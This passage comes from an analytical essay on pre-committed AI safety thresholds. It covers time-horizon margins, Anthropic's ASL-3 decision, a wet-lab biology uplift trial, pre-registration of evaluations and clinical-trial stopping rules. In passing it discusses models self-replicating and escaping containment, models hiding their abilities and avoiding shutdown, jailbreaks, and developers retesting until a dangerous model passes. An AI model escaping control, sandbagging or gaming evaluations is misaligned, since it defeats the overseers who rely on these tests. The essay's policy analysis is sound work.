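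| 4 months | 20 hours | 95 hours |
| 2 months | 2.5 hours | 57 hours |

The seven-month figure is METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for recent models, which would make the margin nearly 11. The two-month row shows the effect of a doubling in pace like the one METR estimated at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, gives the range of uncertainty for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured the speed-up on a different scale, so applying it to time horizons is only an illustration. Dividing a four-month doubling time by those factors would give a margin anywhere from 15 to 512. At 512, the warning would have to come at 19 minutes, a level the leading models have already passed.

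Lowering the line is therefore a poor response to fast progress. Preparing earlier works much better, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Righetti reached a similar conclusion from experience. He separates the date by which a company must start building safeguards from the date by which they must work reliably, and argues that safeguards should be ready before a decisive study finds that a model needs them. Early use also gives developers time to make the filters block fewer harmless questions.

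The margin formula requires a measure that grows steadily, and time horizons only partly do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship between task length and difficulty is closer to the one METR assumed, so the problem matters less for current models than it did for older ones.

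The horizon's growth rate is also easier to estimate than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is nearly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. So a developer may know fairly well how wide its margin should be without knowing whether its model is inside it.

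### Ruling danger out or showing it

Most published rules specify who has to prove what, sometimes only by implication, rather than giving a probability. Under "act unless danger is ruled out", the developer must add safeguards or halt until it can show that the model is safe enough. Under "act once danger is shown", the developer may continue until somebody shows that the model is dangerous.

Under the formula, halting until danger is ruled out and halting only once danger is shown are the same rule with different lines. Someone might count danger as ruled out below 2% and as shown above 90%. Waiting for 90% makes sense only if a needless halt is nine times as bad as a missed danger, and hardly anyone would say that when the danger is a pandemic. A better reason to ask for proof is that small probabilities are easy to assert and hard to check, so a 2% line gives a great deal of power to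 whoever produces the estimate.

The grey zone lies between the two lines, where one rule requires action and the other does not. This zone can be wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A company that had set the 20-hour warning line from the example above could neither show nor rule out that the model had crossed it, because 20 hours is well inside that interval.

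METR had tried to prevent this by enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026 from 170 to 228 and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This made its estimates for the best models of the time noticeably tighter. By early March, according to Cotra, a new model had again nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure. The test still had few of the longest tasks, and for many of them METR had estimated the human time rather than measured it.

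### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

The best-documented use of "act unless danger is ruled out" concerns biological weapons. When Anthropic announced its decision, it explained that its policy required stronger safeguards even for a model that had not reached a capability threshold, unless the company had found the model to be "sufficiently far below" one.

A model would reach Anthropic's threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold had no numerical cutoff. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below it not to need ASL-3 safeguards, though the model had improved somewhat on tasks used as proxies for parts of weapons work. The company expected a later model to come close to the threshold, and it decided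 to prepare the stronger safeguards for its next frontier model whether or not they proved necessary.

That model was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, which improved less and did not come near the threshold.

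None of this established that Opus 4 had crossed the line. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He was concerned that the model could help a novice terrorist, someone like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, make a far more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible.

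Anthropic switched on two sets of protections. To prevent misuse, it turned on the classifiers that screen questions and answers, at first only for biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to report "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past all the defences. To prevent theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at a low speed.

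These measures were less disruptive than a halt. The screening added a moderate amount of computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, though Anthropic could exempt customers it had vetted. The burden inside the company was greater than this suggests. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how keeping the filters running drew in many departments that had other priorities. He and the company both credit the policy with producing the result, but he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

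The decision looks right by the formula, since a chance of mass casualties well below 1% would have justified a filter. But the launch went ahead, so the case provides little evidence about whether a company would pause over the same doubt.

Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold, so the next step was to get better evidence.

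### The wet-lab trial

Tests that give better evidence cost more. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, describes three kinds of test. The cheapest compares a new model with one already judged safe, which works only if the new model is no more capable. The second checks whether a model can remove a particular obstacle to an attack, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The most expensive simulates a large part of the attack with and without the model, much like Karnofsky's ideal evaluation.

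The largest published study of this last sort comes from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 76 participants access to the internet without AI, and the other 77 access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instruction in the work.

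The trial's five tasks together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Before the trial began, the researchers publicly recorded that they would count the middle three tasks as the core. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

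Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to mean anything. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Its lead was clearest in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

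When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The top of that range makes a very large average effect unlikely for those models and users.

The result surprised people who study the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey in which 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the outcome. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts for the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial's designers had planned for 18.8% and 40.4%, which were further from the result.

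Because so few people finished, the trial was much weaker than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it triples a novice's odds, and the trial would raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Someone who had put the chance of danger at 10% should lower it to about 3% after seeing the result. If doubling the odds is enough to count as dangerous, they should lower it only to about 7%.

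Both figures are still above the 2% line. They are based only on whether the trial was a pass or a fail, but the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks, which is somewhat more reassuring than a bare pass. "Significantly assist" could mean either a doubling or a tripling. For someone who started at 5%, the chance falls to 3.4% if danger means a doubling, which is above the line, and to 1.5% if it means a tripling, which is below it.

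Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, still thought it was very informative. It led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. It also established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of dispute. That baseline would help people interpret a later trial that found AI raised success by, say, 15 percentage points.

The larger problem was speed. The trial cost about as much as a good written benchmark, $1.9 million, but it took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication in February 2026. If models' biological skill grew as fast as METR's time horizon, which nobody has shown, it would have quadrupled in that time.

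Righetti proposed running such trials about twice a year, to check the quick tests that companies use in between. He limited the proposal to releases that a company can reverse. A developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result if it has kept its model's weights private, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), made the trial look even less reassuring. It re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people in the AI group chose the right materials but only 12 of them produced the right result, so poor hands-on skill seemed to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success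 rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%, about twice what the first count implied.

Much of the failure came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. These models also handle badly written questions better. The need for practical skill is presumably still an obstacle, but it protects less than the trial's headline result suggested. Better models can remove the rest of the protection seen in the trial.

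### The grey zone

In February 2026, Anthropic called its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and gave biology as its example. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it had no strong argument that the risk was either low or high. The company had supported an extensive wet-lab trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished.

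Anthropic did not name the trial. Active Site's is an obvious candidate, because the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it and the paper had appeared six days before the announcement. But on the day of the announcement, Karnofsky said the results of a "well-resourced" trial were still to come, so Anthropic may have meant a different one.

Nine months after activating the safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks, more broadly, that it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for a campaign for worldwide action to have a realistic chance. He expects a long period when developers can't make a good case that risks are low and no one can make a widely convincing case that they are high. If one company paused alone during that period, he argues,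 others would mostly see it as raising a false alarm. This reasoning helped justify Anthropic's decision to give up its commitment to pause.

Anthropic had put the burden of proof on itself, while the governments and competitors it hoped to persuade mostly wanted to see the danger first. The same evidence was therefore enough under Anthropic's rule but not under theirs. Wording the threshold more precisely, for example by specifying how large an increase in a novice's success counts as significant, would have helped a little, but it would not have changed what those governments and competitors required.

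The argument is weaker as a criticism of triggers in general. In May 2025 the trigger worked as intended, because the company was in doubt and followed the rule for such cases. But the expectation that the evidence would also persuade everyone else proved wrong.

"Act unless danger is ruled out" has a different weakness, which gets worse as models improve. Once a model passes every quick test, the developer cannot rule out danger for that model or any stronger successor, so the rule applies permanently, regardless of new results. That is tolerable if the rule requires a filter, but a conditional pause becomes a ban with no obvious way to end unless somebody has specified what evidence would lift it and can collect that evidence before the next model arrives.

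### Measurement in late 2026

Biological capabilities might be unusually hard to test, because the decisive tests need people, cells and months of work. Software capabilities are easier to test, since a computer can check most of the answers. Yet the capabilities that Kinniment and colleagues found harder to measure in November 2026 were those relevant to AI research, which is largely software work.

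METR's update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the models continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

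This is likely because companies train models heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can mark the work automatically. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

The choice of tasks could determine whether a threshold on automated AI research is met. A company that had to rule out the danger would struggle to do so because models do well on long coding tasks, while one that could wait for proof would cite their weak results on judgment. Open-ended tasks are probably closer to what a researcher does, but people have to mark them, which makes them slow to run and their scores easier to dispute. People also have to write the tests, because models cannot yet design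 useful replacements for those that are becoming too easy for them.

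## Writing down in advance what a result will mean

People have less to dispute about a test score if they all agree on what it will mean before they see it. Scientists do something similar when they pre-register an experiment, publicly recording their prediction, method and planned analysis before they collect the data.

*Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI researchers write down in advance what a result will mean. It calls the alternative "postdiction", in which someone thinks of a hypothesis to explain data they have already seen. Hindsight makes the hypothesis look like what anyone would have expected, and readers who mistake it for a prediction will put too much confidence in it.

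AI companies are more tempted than most researchers to explain away an unwelcome result. Suppose a model scores unexpectedly well on a weapons quiz the week before its launch, and someone at the company points out that similar questions have been on the internet for years. That may well be true. But the company could have raised it before the test, and it would probably have kept quiet if the model had done badly.

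Pre-registration is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). The study tested whether models look more or less safe when they run inside scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps. The researchers registered 29 analysis choices in advance and found that the scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect on safety. They also committed beforehand to treating a difference within two percentage points as no real difference, so they could not decide after seeing the results whether a small gap was alarming.

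### What the record would contain

The record for a trigger has to cover more than it would in most science, because somebody must act on the result. The following invented record might have prevented the dispute over self-replication.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model can escape from a guarded computer system and start a working copy of itself elsewhere without human help. |
| Method | A named version of the model makes 100 attempts against defences that the company has approved as realistic. Testers may spend two weeks improving their prompts first, and must report every prompt they tried. |
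| Reading of each outcome | Three or more escapes show the ability. After one or two, the testers make 300 more attempts, and any further escape shows it. No escapes means that the success rate is probably below 3%. |
| Excuses ruled out | "The testers told it to escape." "The defences were unrealistic." "Better prompts would have worked." |
| Action | If the model has shown the ability, the company runs it only on isolated machines until 300 attempts against improved defences all fail. |

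The 3% comes from the number of attempts. If the true success rate were 3%, all 100 attempts would fail only about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the lowest rate a test should be able to detect, along with the decision criteria. Otherwise a company can report "no escapes" after ten attempts and let readers assume that escape is impossible.

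Testers also need to settle small details of method in advance. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses the other 50. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the testers leave them out. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that requires researchers to make such choices in advance. They must also disclose how many prompts they tried while developing the test and, if an AI system marks the answers, which version they used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for a record written before anyone builds the test, including the rules for choosing and excluding tasks.

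Most of this covers how to run a test, and much less covers what the result will mean. Active Site registered the core tasks of its trial, but that could not settle what "significantly assist" meant in Anthropic's policy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, comes closer to settling what a result will mean. At a minimum, a developer must state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party would let the developer keep hazardous details private.

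### Two experts and one result

Recording exactly what a result means will not make people agree about the danger. Suppose one expert thinks a certain danger has a 20% chance of being real, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 0.1%. Before a test, they agree that an alarming result is 50% likely if the danger is real and 5% likely if it is not, so the result is ten times as likely if the danger is real.

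Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the danger is real ÷ probability of the result if it is not)

The worried expert starts at odds of 1 to 4. The alarming result multiplies those odds by ten, giving 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71%. The sceptic starts at 1 to 999 and moves to 10 to 999, or about 1%. If the alarming result does not appear, both lower their estimates.

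| | Before the test | After the alarming result | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 20% | 71% | 12% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1% | 0.05% |

They agree completely about what the evidence means, yet the alarming result has widened the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 70. The sceptic would reach 50% only after three such results, each independent of the others.

These two experts can rationally disagree without contradicting a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that, under the theorem, rational people cannot disagree if they start from identical probabilities and it is common knowledge what each of them now believes. The two experts started from different probabilities, and the theorem does not specify what those probabilities should have been.

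The test doesn't change what either expert wants to do. With an action threshold of 2%, as in the earlier example, the worried expert wants a halt whatever the test shows, and the sceptic never does. To settle what the company should do, they must also agree on what action will follow each result, for instance that the company will halt if the alarming result appears and otherwise go ahead.

Both the sceptic and the worried expert have some reason to sign. The sceptic sees only a 5% chance of the result, so promising to halt if it occurs seems to risk little. The worried expert puts the chance at 14%, and accepts a launch at a 12% risk in return for a halt in the cases that look worst. This compromise requires both sides to have something to lose. A company that can already launch as it pleases has little reason to sign unless regulators, customers or its own staff are pressing it to.

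### Blaming the test

The experts also have to agree that the test worked. A theory predicts a test result only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the equipment works and that the test resembles the real situation. When a prediction fails, its author can always give up one of those assumptions and keep the theory.

This can be quite reasonable. Suppose both experts allow a 20% chance that the test is artificial, in which case the alarming result is 50% likely whether or not the danger is real. The overall chance of that result if there is no danger then rises from 5% to 14%. The result is now only about 3.6 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. After seeing it, the worried expert puts the danger at 47% and the sceptic puts it at 0.4%. The worried expert now thinks it 47% likely that the test was artificial, while the sceptic thinks it 71% likely, because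 someone who is nearly sure there is no danger will find a bad test the best explanation for an alarming result.

People who fear AI can make excuses too. If a model passes, they can say that the testers prompted it badly or that it hid its abilities. Both can happen, so forbidding these objections would be foolish. It is better to turn each foreseeable excuse into a check before the test. For example, if the setup might provoke alarming behaviour from any model, the testers can first try it on an old model that everyone considers harmless. An objection that nobody foresaw could justify repeating the test, but the required action would stay in force meanwhile.

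Agreeing on a test may also mean choosing a weaker one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which scientists with rival views design experiments together. Some theories of consciousness predicted an experiment's outcome only with extra assumptions, so their supporters had little confidence in those predictions. Looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can also lead to experiments on side issues. An AI company and its critics could likewise agree on a test because neither side has much at stake in the result.

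### Searching for a question that would settle it

The most careful attempt to find evidence that would bring the two sides together took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting events, and two subject experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved many of the concerned participants.

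Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks to summarise each other's views. Their summaries were good, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned median fell from 25% to 20%, although three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the political response to AI.

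Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. Of these, the question that would most narrow the gap was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, much like that of the sceptic in the example above.

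The researchers calculated the effect on every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A yes would widen the gap, moving them to 0.22% and 30.5%. A no, meaning the evaluators found nothing, would narrow it by lowering the concerned participant to 19.4% while the sceptic stayed at about 0.2%. They calculated an expected gap of 21.5 points after the answer, about 5% smaller than before (the rounded figures give 21.7).

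Some participants had already explained why a yes would not worry them. One sceptic noted that a model might have the abilities "only barely", that a yes did not require it to harm anyone, and that the discovery would probably lead people to build better safeguards. Some concerned participants said that a yes would reassure them slightly, because it would show that evaluators could catch such behaviour in time. These people would have to agree on whether a yes was good or bad news before they could agree on a ratio like the ten in the example.

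Logic partly explains the small effect. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because that alone would put their estimate above 0.1% today. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study, adds that if one question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably already disagree less. The study did not examine how participants would respond to several surprising answers together, which might change their estimates much more.

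Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five well-known alignment researchers. Scientists in other fields seem only a little more flexible. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of those surveyed described some change of belief after such a project, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

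The participants agreed more about what to do than about the probabilities. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Another called 1% "a high risk". Nobody asked the participants to negotiate a rule, though they might have found that easier than agreeing on a probability.

### Later forecasts

The institute has since checked some predictions from its 2022 tournament, in which 169 forecasters and experts made predictions about threats to humanity. The sceptics in the 2023 study had come from that tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progress surprised both superforecasters and subject experts. On four measures, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average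 probability of 9.7% to what happened, and subject experts 24.6%.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, the more worried and less worried groups were about equally accurate, and the better forecasters held no consistent view on long-term risk. Accuracy about the next few years has so far provided little evidence about who is right about 2100.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* came much closer to a pre-registered interpretation. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which the median respondent did not expect until after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that models had already matched such a team. The experts' own forecasts therefore implied that the risk was already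 five times their baseline, but the survey did not commit anyone to act on that result.

Even a carefully worded question can miss the event that people have in mind. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave it a 50% chance by 2030. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the order did not count because the models were already on the market.

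The wording worked, since nobody had to argue about the answer. But a company that had promised to act when a government first restricted a model could have used the same distinction to do nothing. Anyone writing a trigger should therefore test it on near misses like this one before signing.

### The cost of waiting for proof

A rule that requires evidence of danger before it applies may take effect too late. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect dangers that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those successes made it easier for engineers to discount warnings, even though a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still have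 a 39% chance of completing nine flights safely.

Casper and his co-authors also point out that the companies facing regulation control much of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s went further, paying for biased research and insisting that the science was too uncertain to act on. Casper and his co-authors do not think everyone who asks for evidence is using these tactics. They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules.

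Pre-registration deals with part of this problem, because anyone who asks for more research has to say how much would be enough. It also exposes unreasonable standards. If a company will accept only an actual epidemic as proof that its model can help cause one, critics can object before an epidemic happens.

Writing down in advance what a result will mean does not help if the company never runs the test, or runs it so badly that the result is worthless. The record therefore needs a deadline and a default. It might say that the safeguards take effect on 1 June unless a valid test has shown by then that they are unnecessary, so that the company cannot avoid them by delaying the test.

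### Lines from 2020

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short post on a discussion forum, describes an if-then commitment that AI developers could have made in 2020. They would have promised to pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or acted to some degree as an agent, pursuing goals by itself. The post argues that models have now done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have fully put them in place.

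The post does describe a real danger. If each model is only slightly more alarming than the last, people can get used to behaviour that would have shocked them a few years earlier. Some readers may doubt that models have really crossed the lines, but the post also argues that a system should not have to be definitely dangerous before somebody restricts it.

But the commitment is imaginary, and its author wrote it knowing what models had gone on to do. Pre-registration exists to prevent this kind of postdiction. Someone with the opposite view could as easily imagine a 2020 commitment whose conditions no model has yet met. The thresholds are also very loose. Acting as an agent "to some degree" would cover a lot of harmless software, and the post does not specify how researchers would establish that they agreed.

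The 2023 collaboration asked participants in advance how they would respond if, by 2030, there were at least four peer-reviewed examples of models pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation or acquiring resources. This is close to the first of the post's lines. The median member of each group said that it would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe at all. One concerned participant said that such behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate".

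This shows that well-informed people, including worried ones, did not all regard such behaviour as a red line. It doesn't quite refute the post, because the concerned participants thought the examples 65% likely to appear, so their estimates already allowed for them. A person can also want a pause without becoming more worried.

The virologists' test supports the post better, because experts said what crossing that line would mean before they knew that models had crossed it. It also supports the reply that later understanding can justify moving a line. After Active Site's trial, anyone who had treated a high score on a written test as a sign of danger had a reason to raise the line. Later evidence that newer models give better advice was a reason to lower it again.

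Karnofsky makes the general case for revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but that people should not presume a change is bad. A commitment can make it harder to do the wrong thing, but if it rests on a wrong guess about the future, it makes it harder to do the right thing. He worries, for example, that Anthropic's early focus on preventing the theft of model weights drew effort away from more ordinary security work.

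Early rules will contain mistakes, and a company would be foolish to make rules it could never correct. But a company that wants to launch a model will also find it easy to believe that its old threshold was a mistake. One check is to ask whether the reason for moving the threshold would have persuaded people before they knew the result. The laboratory trial passes this check because anyone could have said in advance that poor results from novices would count against relying on the written test. It is a much weaker reason to say that a model crossed the threshold and nothing bad happened, since the engineers who discounted the warnings about Challenger could point to nine successful flights.

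## How criteria fixed in advance have fared outside AI

AI companies have had pre-committed triggers only since 2023, but people in other fields have fixed criteria in advance for much longer, and some of their rules have produced results that somebody powerful did not want. Medicine has the best record, though it is uneven. Neuroscientists, the World Bank and the European Union each had trouble with a different part of the trigger.

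### When to stop a clinical trial

A clinical trial that compares two treatments can take years. If one turns out to be much better, it would be wrong to leave half the patients on the other until the planned end, so researchers also analyse the results along the way. But each extra analysis is another chance to mistake a fluke for a real difference between the treatments.

Researchers usually express the difference between two groups as a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). If the treatments are equally good, the score will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so a researcher who checks once, at the end, has a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. The risk is higher if the researcher checks repeatedly and stops as soon as the score leaves that range.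 In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, it was above 8% with two checks and above 11% with four.

A stopping boundary corrects for this with a stricter cutoff at each look, so that the total risk stays at 5%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* defines two of the best-known versions. Pocock's boundary has the same cutoff throughout. O'Brien and Fleming's starts very high and falls as the data accumulate. With *K* equally spaced looks, their cutoff at look *k* is

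*c* × √(*K*/*k*)

where *c* is whatever number holds the total risk at 5%. For four looks, *c* is about 2.02.

| Share of the data collected | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.96 | 2.36 | 4.05 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 2.36 | 2.86 |
| 75% | 1.96 | 2.36 | 2.34 |
| 100% | 1.96 | 2.36 | 2.02 |

If the treatments were equally good, about one trial in 20,000 would score beyond 4.05 at the first look. Only an overwhelming early result will stop the trial, which is sensible because early results are noisy. The final cutoff is barely stricter than the cutoff for a trial with no early looks. In the same simulations, adding one early look under this rule raised the maximum size of the trial from 500 people per group to no more than 519.

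Researchers have to choose the boundary before the trial starts. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, they can still change the number and timing of their looks at the data if they have fixed a "spending function", a schedule for how much of the 5% error risk they may use up by each stage. This is a good model for an amendment rule because it lets people adjust the procedure without increasing the total risk of error.

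Whether a trial stops early can depend on which stopping boundary it uses. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied different boundaries to data from a finished trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. These included futility boundaries, at which researchers stop because the new treatment is unlikely to prove better. Results were measured as a hazard ratio, with values below 1 favouring the new treatment. Under the O'Brien–Fleming plan, the ratio at the second interim analysis was 0.87 and the futility boundary was 0.88, so the trial would have continued. The Pocock plan needed a larger trial, so its second analysis used more data. The ratio in that analysis was 0.88 and the boundary was 0.85, so the trial would have stopped. A researcher who chose the boundary after seeing these figures could have justified either decision.

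### Why monitoring boards have discretion

Large trials usually have an independent monitoring board, a group of doctors and statisticians who see the results while the people running the trial do not. The board normally treats the statistical boundary for stopping the trial as strong advice, because the boundary covers only one outcome and the board has to consider the patients' overall welfare. A drug may cross the boundary for preventing heart attacks while deaths from other causes are rising, or another trial may have just reported the opposite result. Protocols also tend to be worded in ways that leave room for judgment. *To continue or not to continue?*, the plan for a Dutch trial of antipsychotic drugs, has an independent statistician check the results after one and three years, and the researchers "can" stop if *p* is below 0.0021 at the first check or 0.0105 at the second (*p* is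 the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good).

A board that uses this discretion to declare success before the results cross the boundary increases the risk of a false claim that the treatment works, but stopping early for fear of harm or continuing past the boundary to learn more does not. An AI trigger could be designed similarly, so that the adjudicator can order a pause that the rule does not require but cannot waive one that it does.

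Trials also have a planned final analysis. Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945, which factories used for quality control, had none. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* explains that testing under Wald's method continues while the results stay in a "zone of indifference" between two hypotheses, which may be forever. Anthropic found itself in a similar grey zone over biological weapons. A trial with a maximum size avoids this problem because the researchers have agreed what to conclude if the data run out and the answer is still unclear.

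Repeated looks are a problem for AI developers too, but for them the dangerous error is a false negative, in which a dangerous model passes. If a test catches 80% of dangerous models and its runs are independent, a developer that reruns it after each unwelcome result gives a dangerous model a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A developer that may retest therefore needs a stricter standard for a pass.

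### Trials that changed their outcomes

Medical researchers also commit in advance to the outcomes they will report, but they keep this commitment much less reliably. They have to register these outcomes because a trial that measures 20 unrelated things will more likely than not find a "significant" difference in at least one by luck. Reporting different outcomes without saying so is called outcome switching.

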